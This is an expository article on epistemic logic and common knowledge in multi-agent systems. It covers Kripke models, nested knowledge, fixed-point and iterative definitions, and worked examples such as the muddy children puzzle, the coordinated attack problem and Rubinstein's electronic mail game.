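# Common knowledge in multi-agent systems: nested knowledge, fixed points and compact state representations

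## Agents, possible worlds and knowledge about knowledge

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. Georg Henrik von Wright began its modern form in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it the interpretation that most of the field still uses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Much of the work since the 1980s concerns groups of agents, where an agent is anything that can hold information and act on it, such as a person, a robot or a processor in a network. Members of a group know facts about the world, and they may or may not know what the other members know. Much coordinated behaviour depends on this knowledge about knowledge. Common knowledge is the extreme case, in which everyone in the group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

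Suppose Ada and Ben each secretly peek at a coin in a closed box and see heads. Both know the coin's face, and each may well think the other doesn't. Now suppose instead that they open the box together, so that each sees the coin and sees the other seeing it. They know the same thing about the coin in both cases, but they know different things about each other, and this affects what they do. After a secret peek, Ben might offer to bet on heads, hoping that Ada takes tails. After they look together, the offer would be pointless because Ben knows that Ada has seen heads.

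This scene appears often in the literature. *Epistemic Logic and Information Update* (Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, 2009) starts from a version with one person. *DELPHIC* (2023) is a paper on epistemic planning, the search for a sequence of actions that brings about a stated condition on what agents know or believe. In one of its test problems, "Coin in the Box", three agents can open the box, look, and alert or distract one another.

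### Worlds and links

A possible world is a description of how things might be, complete at least in the respects that matter to the problem. In a one-person example, Amina enters a room and learns that a closed box on the table contains a coin lying flat. Two worlds fit what she has learned, one with heads up and one with tails up. When she opens the box and sees heads, she rules out the tails world.

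An agent knows a statement exactly when it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. Before Amina opens the box, she knows that the coin shows heads or tails, because that is true in both worlds she considers possible. She does not know that it shows heads, because it shows tails in one of them. After she opens it, only the heads world remains, so she knows that the coin shows heads.

An agent can therefore know that one of several things holds without knowing which, and this is called disjunctive knowledge. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, gives the example of a father who must collect a birthday present from one of two post offices and does not know which one has it. His information consists of two states, one for each office. He knows that the present is at the first or the second office because this is true in both states, but he does not know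 that it is at the first because this is true in only one.

With several agents, the worlds that one agent cannot rule out differ from those that another cannot, and they also vary from world to world. So the model needs links. For each agent, the accessibility relation links a world to every world the agent cannot rule out there. A set of worlds, one accessibility relation per agent, and a record of which basic facts hold in which world together make up a Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke. Truth at a world w then has four rules:

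- A basic fact p is true at w if the record lists it as true there.
- "Not φ" is true at w if φ is not true at w.
- "φ and ψ" is true at w if both are true at w.
- K_i φ, read "agent i knows φ", is true at w if φ is true at every world that i's links reach from w.

If a link means that agent i cannot tell two worlds apart, then i's links have three properties. Every world has a link to itself, because no one can tell a world from itself. Links run both ways, because if i cannot tell w from v, then i cannot tell v from w. And if i's links lead from w to v and from v to u, then one leads from w to u. A relation with these properties is called an equivalence relation. It divides the worlds into separate cells, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell.

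### Following the links twice

The fourth rule applies to any φ, including one that is itself about knowledge. This is how the model handles nested knowledge, and it helps to work through one case by hand.

Ben looks into the box while Ada watches, but she cannot see the coin. Ben then leaves the room. Ada might peek while he is away, and both know that she might, but Ben cannot find out whether she did. This gives four possible worlds, since the coin shows either heads or tails and Ada either peeked or did not.

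| World | Coin | Has Ada peeked? | Ada cannot rule out | Ben cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | heads | yes | w1 | w1, w2 |
| w2 | heads | no | w2, w3 | w1, w2 |
| w3 | tails | no | w2, w3 | w3, w4 |
| w4 | tails | yes | w4 | w3, w4 |

Let p stand for "the coin shows heads", a for Ada and b for Ben. In the actual world, w1, the coin shows heads and Ada peeked. Ada's only link from w1 leads back to w1, where p is true, so she knows p. Ben's links from w1 lead to w1 and w2, and p is true at both, so he knows p too.

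The formula K_a K_b p means that Ada knows that Ben knows p. To evaluate it at w1, we start with the outermost operator, K_a. Ada's only link from w1 leads back to w1, so K_a K_b p is true there if K_b p is. Ben's links from w1 reach w1 and w2, and the coin shows heads at both, so K_b p is true at w1, which makes K_a K_b p true there too.

At w1 Ada knows p, but Ben does not know that she does. His links from w1 reach w1 and w2, so K_b K_a p is true at w1 only if Ada knows p at both worlds. At w2 she has not peeked, and her links reach w2 and w3. The coin shows tails at w3, so she does not know p at w2, and K_b K_a p is false at w1. Ben does not know that Ada is ignorant of p either, because he considers w1 possible, and there she has peeked. Ada can work all this out, so at w1 she also knows that Ben does not know that she knows p, written K_a ¬K_b K_a p.

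At world w2, Ada has not looked, so she does not know that Ben knows the coin shows heads. But she does know that Ben knows *whether* it shows heads, because he knows which face is showing at each world she cannot rule out: heads at w2 and tails at w3. People often have this kind of knowledge about each other. For example, a patient can know that the doctor knows a test result even if the patient does not know it.

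Without w4, this is the three-world model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic uses to show that two agents can both know a fact while one of them does not know that the other does. The model needs w1 and w2 as separate worlds, even though the coin shows heads in both, because they differ in what Ada knows. Models for a single agent never need such duplicates, but models for several agents can, and no fixed finite number of worlds is enough for every formula about nested knowledge.

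The depth of nested knowledge in a formula is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) give the exact rule in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*. A basic fact has depth 0, "not" leaves the depth unchanged, "and" takes the larger depth of its two parts, and each knowledge operator adds 1 to the depth of whatever it applies to. So K_a(q and K_b p) has depth 2, while "K_a q and K_b p" has the same facts and operators but depth 1, because neither operator is inside the other.

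### What a group knows

It is less obvious what it means for a group to know something. Halpern and Moses (1990) argue in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that several interpretations are reasonable and that the right one depends on the application.

"Everyone knows p", written E p, holds when each member of the group knows p. At w1, Ada and Ben both know that the coin shows heads, so E p is true there. Ben does not know that E p is true, because he does not know that Ada knows p. Distributed knowledge, written D p, is what the group would know if its members pooled their knowledge. If one member knows q and another knows that q implies p, the group has distributed knowledge of p, even if neither has thought of p.

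A second box shows how to compute both. In *Comparing Knowledge*, Baltag and Smets (2025) put a penny and a quarter in it. Someone tells Alice how the penny lies, tells Bob how the quarter lies, and tells Charles only whether the two coins match. There are four possible worlds, written with the penny first: HH, HT, TH and TT. Suppose both coins show heads. Alice considers HH and HT possible, Bob considers HH and TH possible, and Charles considers HH and TT possible. None of them knows how both coins lie, but any two can work it out by sharing what they know, because HH is the only world they both consider possible.

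A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds in every world that *no* member can rule out. Everyone in the group knows the fact if it holds in every world that *at least one* member cannot rule out. This second list of worlds is longer, so the test is harder to pass. For Alice and Bob, the second list is HH, HT and TH. Each of these worlds has at least one coin showing heads, so both of them know that at least one coin shows heads. If Charles joins the group, TT is added to the list, and it is no longer true that everyone knows this.

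Common knowledge is the strongest of these forms of group knowledge. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone in the group knows it. If everyone knows it, someone does, and if someone does, the group has distributed knowledge of it, which implies that it is true. Halpern and Moses point out that these levels need not be distinct. When processors share one memory and all their knowledge comes from it, any distributed knowledge is also common knowledge, but when each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network, every level is different.

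### Belief, and agents who miss nothing

An agent can know only what is true. If Ben knows that the coin shows heads, then it does. The model guarantees this by linking each world to itself. The actual world is then always among those the agent cannot rule out, so whatever the agent knows must hold there. Beliefs can be false, so a model of belief drops the requirement that every world link to itself, and the worlds an agent considers possible may not include the actual one.

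*Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* gives an example in which a coin lies heads up under a cup, and Anne lifts the cup and looks without Bill noticing. In the actual world, Anne knows that the coin shows heads. Bill's links from that world lead only to two others, in which Anne never looked, one with heads and one with tails. Anne does not know the face in either of them, so Bill wrongly believes that she does not know it. Ben, by contrast, was only unsure, and his links from w1 include w1. Although beliefs can be false, most logicians require them to be consistent, which means that every agent must have at least one link out of every world.

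The definition of knowledge also idealises the agent. If q follows logically from p, then q is true at every world where p is true. So if p is true at every world Ada cannot rule out, q is too, and she knows q. By this definition, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them, including those that nobody has proved. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Hintikka recognised it in 1962, and wrote that a person who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q".

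Links that mean "cannot tell apart" also imply that an agent who knows p knows that she knows it, and that one who does not know p knows that she does not. Philosophers have disputed both principles. Timothy Williamson rejects the first as a general principle because, he argues, much knowledge rests on slightly inexact observation. Hintikka accepted the first but rejected the second. He argued that someone who has learned little cannot rule out a situation in which she knows more, but that in the better-informed situation she could rule out the less informed one. The link between the two situations therefore runs only one way, and without two-way links the second principle fails.

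These are serious objections to possible worlds as an account of how people think, but they have less force against the model's uses in computer science and game theory. Baltag and colleagues liken their idealised agent to motion on a frictionless plane, a simpler case that one studies before the real one. They also argue that when planning against an opponent, it is safer to assume that he already knows everything he could possibly know. One common repair keeps the formal definition but reads K_a p as implicit knowledge, meaning that Ada's information implies p whether or not she has worked it out. Explicit knowledge also requires that she be aware of p. On this reading the agent need not compute anything, but a planner that has to answer questions about nested knowledge must compute the answers, which can be demanding.

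### The idea of common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) begins with a class whose instructor, Peter, is running late. Every student arrives knowing that he will be late, and each may suppose that she is the only one who knows. Then a student says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." Nobody learns anything new about Peter, but his lateness is now common knowledge, meaning that every student knows that every other student knows, knows that they all know that, and so on without end.

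David Hume argued in 1740 that people who coordinate must know what to expect of one another. Thomas Schelling came close to the modern idea of common knowledge in 1960 with his example of a married couple who lose each other in a department store and must guess where the other will think to look. The first mathematical treatment is a 1967 technical report by the sociologist Morris Friedell, published in 1969. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in *Convention*, also in 1969. Stephen Schiffer (1972) and the economist Robert Aumann (1976) each arrived at definitions independently. Aumann is often credited with the first finite method of generating the infinite hierarchy of knowledge about knowledge, although Friedell's work came earlier. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues trace distributed knowledge to an informal discussion by the economist Friedrich Hayek in 1945.

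Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in an analysis of what people have reason to believe. In 1978 he conceded that the name was a poor choice, because a proposition can meet his definition even if it is false or nobody knows it.

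## Common knowledge as an endless conjunction and as a fixed point

The "and so on without end" in common knowledge must be made exact before anyone can prove or compute anything with it, and there are two standard ways to do this. One is an endless conjunction, which requires every level of knowledge to hold. The other is a fixed point, a condition that refers to itself: everyone knows the fact, and everyone knows that the condition holds. The two definitions always agree in models built from possible worlds and links between them, though the proof depends on an assumption about knowers that some logicians reject.

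### Every level at once

Halpern and Moses write E^k p for "everyone knows" applied k times to p. So E^1 p is E p, and E^(k+1) p is E applied to E^k p. Common knowledge of p, written C p, is the conjunction of all of them:

C p = E p and E^2 p and E^3 p and so on, for every k.

Each level E^k p combines statements about what individual agents know. For Ada and Ben, E^2 p is the conjunction of K_a K_a p, K_a K_b p, K_b K_a p and K_b K_b p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that, in general, E^k p holds exactly when every string of k knowledge operators, in any order and with repeats allowed, gives a true statement when applied to p. Two agents have 8 such strings at depth 3 and 1,024 at depth 10.

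Each level is also at least as hard to satisfy as the one before it. Whatever everyone knows is true, so E^(k+1) p implies E^k p, and a group that fails at one depth fails at every greater depth. Therefore, p is common knowledge exactly when the group does not fail at any depth.

### Following chains of links

In a Kripke model, E p holds at a world w if p is true at every world one link away, whichever member of the group the link belongs to. E^2 p holds at w if E p holds at each of those neighbouring worlds, which means that p is true at every world two links away. In general, E^k p holds at w if p is true at the end of every chain of k links from w. So C p holds at w exactly when p is true at every world that a finite chain of links can reach from w, where each link may belong to any member.

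In the example of the box with a penny and a quarter, Alice knows only the penny and Bob knows only the quarter. At HH, both know that at least one coin shows heads. But Alice cannot rule out HT, and at HT Bob could not rule out TT. Two links therefore lead from HH to a world with no heads, so E^2 fails for this fact and it is not common knowledge. Chains from HH reach all four worlds, so Alice and Bob have common knowledge only of what holds in all four, for example that Alice knows which face of the penny is up.

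Aumann's 1976 definition is equivalent but uses cells instead of chains. Merging overlapping cells from all the agents' partitions until none overlap produces a new partition, called the meet. A proposition p is common knowledge at w if p holds throughout the block of the meet that contains w. Two worlds are in the same block exactly when a chain connects them.

In *The Geometry of Knowledge*, van Benthem and Sarenac treat the chains as the links of one additional agent, who knows exactly what is common knowledge in the group. "Everyone knows" does not behave like an agent in this way. On the usual idealisation, an agent who knows p also knows that she knows it, but E p does not imply E E p, as the two-coin example showed.

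### The equation

Suppose C p holds at w, and let v be any world one link away. Then p is true at v. Every world that a chain reaches from v is also one that a chain reaches from w, so C p holds at v as well. Since this goes for every neighbour of w, everyone at w knows both p and C p. The converse is just as short. If p and C p both hold at every neighbour of w, then p holds at every world a chain can reach from w, because any such chain has to pass through a neighbour first. Hence

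C p = E(p and C p).

Halpern and Moses call this the fixed point axiom. If X is the set of worlds where C p holds, then X solves the equation X = E(p and X). This means that X is also the set of worlds where everyone knows that p holds and that the actual world is in X.

According to Lismont and Mongin (1995), in *Belief closure*, common knowledge differs from the levels below it because C p, E C p and E E C p all hold in the same worlds. At the lower levels, everyone can know p without everyone knowing that they do, so one level can hold without the next.

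However, the equation does not determine X. The empty set always solves it, since nobody can know something that is true in no world. There can be many other solutions. If someone rolls a die in front of the whole group, there are six worlds, each linked only to itself. Let p be "the number is even". Everyone knows which number came up, so E(p and X) is the set of worlds in X where the number is even. The solutions are therefore the eight subsets of {2, 4, 6}.

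Most of these are absurd as accounts of common knowledge. Under the empty set, the group would never have common knowledge that the number is even, despite the die being in plain view. Under {2}, the group would arbitrarily have it when the die shows two but not when it shows four. Only the greatest solution, {2, 4, 6}, includes every world in which the condition can hold. Every other solution adds a requirement unrelated to p or to what people know. In any model whose links mean "cannot tell apart", the solutions are the unions of Aumann's blocks in which p holds throughout, and the greatest solution is the union of all such blocks.

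A greatest solution always exists. Call a set of worlds self-supporting if, at each world in it, everyone knows that p holds and that the actual world is in the set. Let U be the union of all self-supporting sets. Anyone who knows that the actual world is in one of these sets also knows that it is in U, so U is self-supporting. Applying the operation to U gives a set that contains U, because U is self-supporting. By the same reasoning, this new set is self-supporting too, so it is one of the sets that make up U and cannot be larger than U. The operation therefore returns U unchanged, which makes U a solution. Every solution is self-supporting, so U contains all the others.

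This is a special case of a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, and it uses only one property of knowledge, that anyone who knows something also knows what follows from it. In *epistemic logic*, this property is called monotonicity. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) uses Tarski's theorem in the same way for a version of common knowledge in which players may come to know a fact at different times. To show that the greatest fixed point for this version equals the endless conjunction, the paper also needs Kleene's theorem, which requires more than monotonicity.

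### Four worlds in a line

Kleene's theorem gives a way to find the greatest solution. The procedure starts with the set of all worlds, applies the operation repeatedly, each time to the previous result, and keeps the worlds that remain after every round. After round k, the remaining worlds are exactly those where E^k p holds.

This example reuses the earlier model in which Ada may have peeked at the coin, with its worlds w1 to w4 numbered 1 to 4. The worlds form a line because Ben cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Ada cannot tell 2 from 3. The coin shows heads in worlds 1 and 2, and Ada has peeked in worlds 1 and 4. Let p be "Ada has not seen tails", which is true in worlds 1, 2 and 3.

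| Round | Worlds left | Why worlds drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | |
| 1 | 1, 2 | At 3 and 4, Ben cannot rule out 4, where p is false |
| 2 | 1 | At 2, Ada cannot rule out 3, which round 1 removed |
| 3 | none | At 1, Ben cannot rule out 2, which round 2 removed |

A fourth round would start from the empty set and return it, so the greatest solution is empty and p is common knowledge at no world. At world 1, depth 2 holds and depth 3 fails. Ben thinks Ada may not have peeked. If she has not, then for all she knows the coin shows tails. If it does show tails, Ben would consider it possible that she has peeked and seen it. So K_b K_a K_b p is false at world 1, although Ben and Ada both know p and each knows that the other does. This reasoning follows the chain 1–2–3–4, whose links belong to Ben, Ada and Ben in turn.

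Removed worlds never return, and after a round that removes nothing, no later round removes anything. In a model with n worlds, at most n rounds can remove any, so p is common knowledge exactly where E^n p holds. Planning software can run the same kind of loop on a partial state to compute a group's common perspective.

The bound holds in some infinite models too. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, cite a result by Fischer and Immerman about systems in which each agent has only finitely many possible internal states. Even if such a system runs for ever and passes through infinitely many situations, C p is equivalent to E^k p for some large enough k, which they describe as a number so large that the agents cannot count up to it. Two situations look alike to an agent when her internal state is the same in both, so a chain that returns to the same state of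 the same agent can be shortened. The shortest chains are therefore no longer than the total number of internal states across all agents. Fagin and colleagues conclude that the infinite definition is not what prevents such a group from reaching common knowledge, because the group already cannot reach some finite level.

No single k works for every model, though. If p is false only at the far end of the line, a longer line makes more levels hold at the first world. For any k, there is a line on which E^k p holds at the first world and E^(k+1) p does not.

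### Proving common knowledge in one step

Those long lines show that no finite proof can derive C p from the premises E p, E^2 p, E^3 p and so on, even though the whole infinite list implies C p. A finite proof can use only finitely many of these premises, the deepest being, say, E^20 p. On a long enough line there is a world where the first twenty levels hold and the next one fails. All the premises used in the proof are true there but C p is false, so the proof cannot be valid.

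Logicians who allow only finite formulas have to axiomatise C in a circular way, as Lismont and Mongin observe. They need the fixed point axiom and an induction rule, which makes C the greatest solution rather than just any solution. In Halpern and Moses's version of the rule, if φ implies that everyone knows both φ and ψ, then φ implies that ψ is common knowledge.

The rule follows from the argument about U, because the rule's premise means that the worlds where φ holds form a self-supporting set for ψ, and the greatest solution contains every such set. Halpern and Moses explain the rule's name with a proof by induction on the number of levels. If φ implies that everyone knows φ and ψ, then whoever knows φ also knows that everyone knows φ and ψ. So φ implies E^2(φ ∧ ψ), then E^3(φ ∧ ψ), and so on.

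Ada and Ben now open the box together. Let φ be "Ada and Ben are looking into the open box together, in full view of each other, and the coin shows heads". Whenever φ is true, both know it. By the rule, it is then common knowledge that the coin shows heads, and neither of them has to work through the hierarchy level by level.

The premise has to hold at every world of the model, not just the actual one. In the line of four worlds, p and E p are both true at world 1, so "if p, then everyone knows p" is true there. But it is false at world 3, so the rule does not apply. Applying it anyway would give the false conclusion that p is common knowledge at world 1.

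Several authors independently arrived at the idea of a fact that cannot be true without everyone knowing it. The economist Paul Milgrom calls it a "public event", Binmore and Brandenburger call it a "common truism", and Lismont and Mongin, who work with belief, use the term "belief-closed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Aumann's framework every commonly known fact follows from a common truism. The truism may be a different fact from the one of interest.

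Lismont and Mongin prove that any single formula true at every world of every Kripke model can be derived from the fixed point axiom, the induction rule and the standard axioms for individual belief.

Common knowledge is still truth at every world a chain can reach, and still a greatest fixed point, in the logic that Zenger (2026) studies in *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge*. Worlds in this logic are stages in the growth of information, and "p or not p" may fail because the information so far may not decide p. The main new condition is that if stage v extends stage w, an agent at w must have a link to every world she has a link to at v. More information can therefore rule worlds out for her but never add any, so she keeps whatever knowledge she had. Instead of the induction rule, Zenger uses cyclic proofs, in which a line of argument may close by returning, under certain conditions, to an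 earlier statement on that line. A computer can decide in exponential time whether any given formula is valid in these logics.

### Where the definitions part

The logician Jon Barwise challenged the accepted equivalence of iteration and the fixed point, the two views above, in *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988). The third view is the shared environment, in which people have common knowledge because they are in a situation together that makes the fact plain to all of them. Barwise argued that no two of the three are equivalent. He considered the fixed point the best analysis of the concept, and thought the shared environment helps explain how people use common knowledge.

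The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several authors after Barwise proved the iterated and fixed-point definitions equivalent after all. This doesn't contradict Barwise, because the proofs assume something he thinks is false of knowledge, namely that anyone who knows infinitely many things one by one also knows their conjunction. The proofs use this assumption to get from "everyone knows each level" to "everyone knows that all the levels hold". It is automatically true in a possible-worlds model, because if p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on are each true at every world Ada cannot rule out, then they are all true together at each of those worlds. Barwise found the corresponding assumption not so implausible for merely having information, at least in finite situations.

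Some logicians use neighbourhood models, which have no links between worlds and instead list the propositions that each agent believes at each world. The only requirement is monotonicity, which means that an agent who believes a proposition also believes whatever follows from it. She may still believe two propositions without believing their conjunction. For example, suppose that believing something means thinking it at least 90 per cent likely. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, a person can then believe of each ticket that it will lose, but she does not believe that they all will.

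Lismont and Mongin show that in such models the fixed point still implies every level E^k, but all the levels together need not imply the fixed point. Their counterexample has worlds numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by one last world, ω. The proposition p is true at every world. At any world, everyone believes exactly those propositions that are true in at least one earlier world.

At world 0 nobody believes anything. From world 1 upwards everyone believes p, because p is true at world 0. From world 2 upwards everyone believes that everyone believes p, because that is true at world 1, and in general E^k p holds from world k upwards. World ω comes after all the numbered worlds, so it is the first world where every finite level holds. Since no lower world satisfies all the levels, nobody at ω believes their conjunction. So p is common belief at ω by the iterative definition but not by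 the fixed-point definition. The fixed-point definition requires a self-supporting set, in which each world has a lower world in the same set. No such set exists, because every descending sequence of these worlds is finite.

An obvious repair is to continue past the finite levels by adding a level at which everyone believes that all the finite levels hold, then another on top of that. If we add a world after ω, the first extra level holds there, but the next one fails. Lismont and Mongin prove that however far one extends the count, some model needs exactly that many rounds. In any given model the process eventually stops at the fixed point, and *Common belief in monotonic epistemic logic* proves the two definitions equivalent once the iteration may run through these infinite stages. However, no single stopping point works for all models. The game theorist Aviad Heifetz showed in 1999, as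 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the fixed point implies mutual knowledge up to any infinite order, but that no conjunction of such orders implies the fixed point.

These believers may tell us little about knowledge, since they cannot combine two beliefs. Van Benthem and Sarenac avoid this problem with models whose agents can combine what they know. An agent in these models knows p at a point if she has a piece of evidence, an open set around that point, throughout which p is true. Any two pieces of evidence combine into a third. What she knows is always true, and she knows that she knows it.

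However, an agent may have evidence for each of infinitely many facts without having evidence for all of them together. Suppose a quantity is zero, and an agent can measure it to any finite precision but never exactly. For every n, a precise enough measurement lets her know that the value is within 1/n of zero. Together these facts imply that the value is exactly zero, which no measurement can establish.

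Van Benthem and Sarenac turn this into a counterexample about common knowledge. The worlds are points in the plane with rational coordinates, and one agent has evidence about horizontal position and the other about vertical position. A sequence of ever smaller squares along the horizontal axis converges on the origin. In the nth square, the nth level of "everyone knows" holds along the axis, but a deeper level fails somewhere on it. Every finite level holds at the origin, but any horizontal interval around the origin contains one of the squares, and so a point where some level fails. The agent with horizontal evidence therefore does not know that all the levels hold. The fixed point fails at the origin, and the iteration that computes it must continue past every finite round.

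This is a stronger result than the neighbourhood example, because the knowers are nearly ideal and fall short only in the infinite case. Van Benthem and Sarenac say it remains to be seen whether the plane models anybody's actual information. Their result on Barwise's third view is mixed. If a shared situation means the pieces of evidence that both agents accept, this view coincides exactly with the fixed point. They also describe a stricter notion, which accepts only evidence that fixes a range in both directions at once, but it makes sense only for models with this product structure.

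The infinite conjunction and the fixed point also differ in a more practical setting. Halpern and Moses define eventual common knowledge, which requires each member to know the fact at some time, but not necessarily at the same time. Suppose that A sends B a message over an unreliable channel, and that the message happens to arrive, as does every acknowledgement in the endless exchange that follows. Each level of nested knowledge is then reached eventually, so "each will at some time know that each will at some time know", continued to any finite depth, is true from the start.

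The fixed point never holds, though. It would require each of them to know the whole condition at some moment, by which only finitely many messages could have arrived. The last of these might have been lost without its sender being able to tell, so the condition would also have to hold in a case with one message fewer. Repeating this argument leads to a case with no messages at all, where the condition would still have to hold even though B never learns anything. Here again, each person eventually knows every level but never knows them all at one time. Halpern and Moses use the fixed point to define eventual common knowledge because it keeps the counterparts of the axiom and the induction rule, and it is the notion that matches actions everyone is guaranteed to take eventually.

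Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, addresses the same problem for knowledge gained by experiment. The agents are scientists who are not allowed to communicate and who can retract a conclusion only a limited number of times. A scientist has a true reason to believe P if some true proposition, called a witness, implies P given her evidence, and she can settle the witness without exceeding her limit. For instance, Bob wants to know whether Alice's account will, from some time on, always hold enough collateral. He cannot settle this directly, since the balance might always dip again. But he can settle "it dips at most twice and then stays sufficient" with no more than five changes of mind. If his limit is five and the account in fact dips once, he has a true reason to believe that it will hold enough collateral from some time on.

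In the endless conjunction, everyone has some true reason to believe P, everyone has some true reason to believe that everyone has such a reason, and so on. Each statement may rest on a different reason, and Namachivayam notes that the agents may have no way to combine infinitely many reasons into one. Every statement can then be true without anyone having one reason that supports them all. Namachivayam therefore defines common inductive knowledge by a fixed point axiom and an induction rule, as the weakest condition that implies P and that everyone can inductively know whenever it holds.

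David Lewis's original account in *Convention* is stricter and resembles Barwise's shared environment. It requires a single state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe obtains, and that indicates to everyone both that P and that everyone has reason to believe it obtains. Namachivayam proves that a true witness of this kind is sufficient for common inductive knowledge but argues that it is not necessary, because different people may have different true reasons for the same conclusion.

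## Why finite depth falls short, and when common knowledge can arise

A finite depth of nested knowledge is enough for some tasks, and the muddy children puzzle is the standard example. Other tasks, including some that look just as ordinary, need every level, so even E^1000 cannot replace common knowledge for them.

### Muddy children

In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead except her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if her own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, answer truthfully and all speak at once. They all answer no to the first k − 1 questions, and the muddy children answer yes to the kth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version of the puzzle in 1953 and remarked that it was already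 well known.

If k is at least 2, every child can see mud, so the father tells them something they all already know. Yet without his statement they would keep answering no forever.

Let m be the fact that at least one child is muddy. A possible world is a list of who is muddy. Each child's links from a world lead back to it and to the one world that differs only in her own forehead, so each link changes at most one forehead. From a world with k muddy children, any chain of k − 1 links ends in a world where someone is still muddy, so E^(k−1) m holds. A chain of k links that changes each muddy forehead to clean in turn ends in the world where everyone is clean, so E^k m fails. For example, suppose only Ann, Bob and Cat are muddy. Ann can't rule out that she is clean. If she were, Bob would see only Cat's mud and couldn't rule out that he was clean. If he were clean too, Cat would see no mud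 and couldn't rule out that nobody was muddy.

The father's public statement removes the all-clean world, so m holds in every remaining world and is common knowledge. A child who saw no mud would now say yes at once, so the first round of no's rules out every world with exactly one muddy child. The second round rules out the worlds with two. After k − 1 rounds, every remaining world has at least k muddy children. A muddy child sees only k − 1, so she knows she is muddy too.

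If the father asks without first announcing m, then in every world each child considers possible another world that differs only in whether she is muddy. No child could answer yes in any world, so a "no" rules out nothing, however often he asks. Telling each child m privately would not help either, as Halpern and Moses point out. The public announcement makes m common knowledge, but E^k m would be enough for k muddy children to work out their state, which is one level more than they had. Three muddy children need three levels and twenty need twenty, so no single finite depth is enough for every number of muddy children.

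### Two generals

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. On this night, he happens to get through every time.

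General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". When it arrives, B knows A's plan, but A does not know that B knows it. B sends an acknowledgement, and when it arrives, A knows that B knows. But B cannot tell that it arrived, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge, and the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

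No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose n is the smallest number of delivered messages after which some plan guarantees one. n cannot be zero, because B would never hear of the attack without a message. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had not. The plan guarantees that the other general attacks whenever he does, so the other would attack without receiving it. Then n − 1 messages would be enough, which contradicts the choice of n.

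Halpern and Moses show that the generals cannot coordinate an attack because they lack common knowledge. If they follow a plan on which they only ever attack together, a general who is attacking knows his own decision and the plan, so he knows that both are attacking. "Both are attacking" therefore implies that everyone knows it, and by the induction rule it is common knowledge. But if messages can get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages, and without messages the generals do not attack. So under any plan on which they only attack together, neither general ever attacks. The same holds if every message is sure to arrive but there is no upper limit on how late it can be.

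### The electronic mail game

These generals insist on certainty. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that, in a closely related game, players who instead weigh likely gains against likely losses never risk the equivalent of attacking, even after a hundred acknowledgements.

Two players each choose A or B. More than half the time they are in game a, where both gain if both choose A. Otherwise they are in game b, where both gain if both choose B. In either game, a player who chooses B alone loses more than either player could gain by coordinating, while a player who chooses A alone loses nothing. Only the first player learns which game it is. In game b, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers then reply to each other automatically until a message gets lost. Each message has the same small chance ε of getting lost, and each player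 sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

Suppose the first player chooses A in game a. A second player who has received nothing thinks that game a is much more likely than a lost message, so he also chooses A. A first player who has sent one message and had no reply knows that either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with the slightly smaller probability (1 − ε)ε. In the more likely case, the second player has received nothing and chooses A. Choosing B would therefore give her a better than even chance of a loss larger than the possible gain, so she chooses A. The same reasoning applies to a second player who has received one message, a first player who has sent two, and so on without end.

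Both players therefore choose A however many messages get through. If ε is one in a million, they exchange about a million messages on average in game b and still choose A. If game b were common knowledge, choosing B together would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing her choice alone.

*Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and that it extends to larger groups who meet publicly but never all at once. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, by contrast, a mediator informs both players on equal terms. If messages rarely fail, the players can then choose the riskier and more rewarding action, even though the most they ever achieve is that each knows which game they are playing. The paper concludes that the way the players communicate matters more than how many levels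 of knowledge they reach.

### Common belief with high probability

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, defined a probabilistic substitute for common knowledge that helps to explain both results. A person p-believes something if she gives it a probability of at least p. An event is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event is happening and everyone p-believes the fact whenever that event happens. The p-evident event plays the same role as a self-supporting set does for common knowledge, and when p equals 1, common p-belief and common knowledge are essentially the same.

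In the electronic mail game, "this is game b" is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more. Any event made up of situations in game b has an earliest situation, the one in which the fewest messages got through. In that situation, one player cannot rule out the situation just before it, which is game a if the earliest situation is the one where no message got through. The previous situation is outside the event, and she thinks it more likely than the earliest one. She therefore gives the event a probability below one half, so the event is not p-evident.

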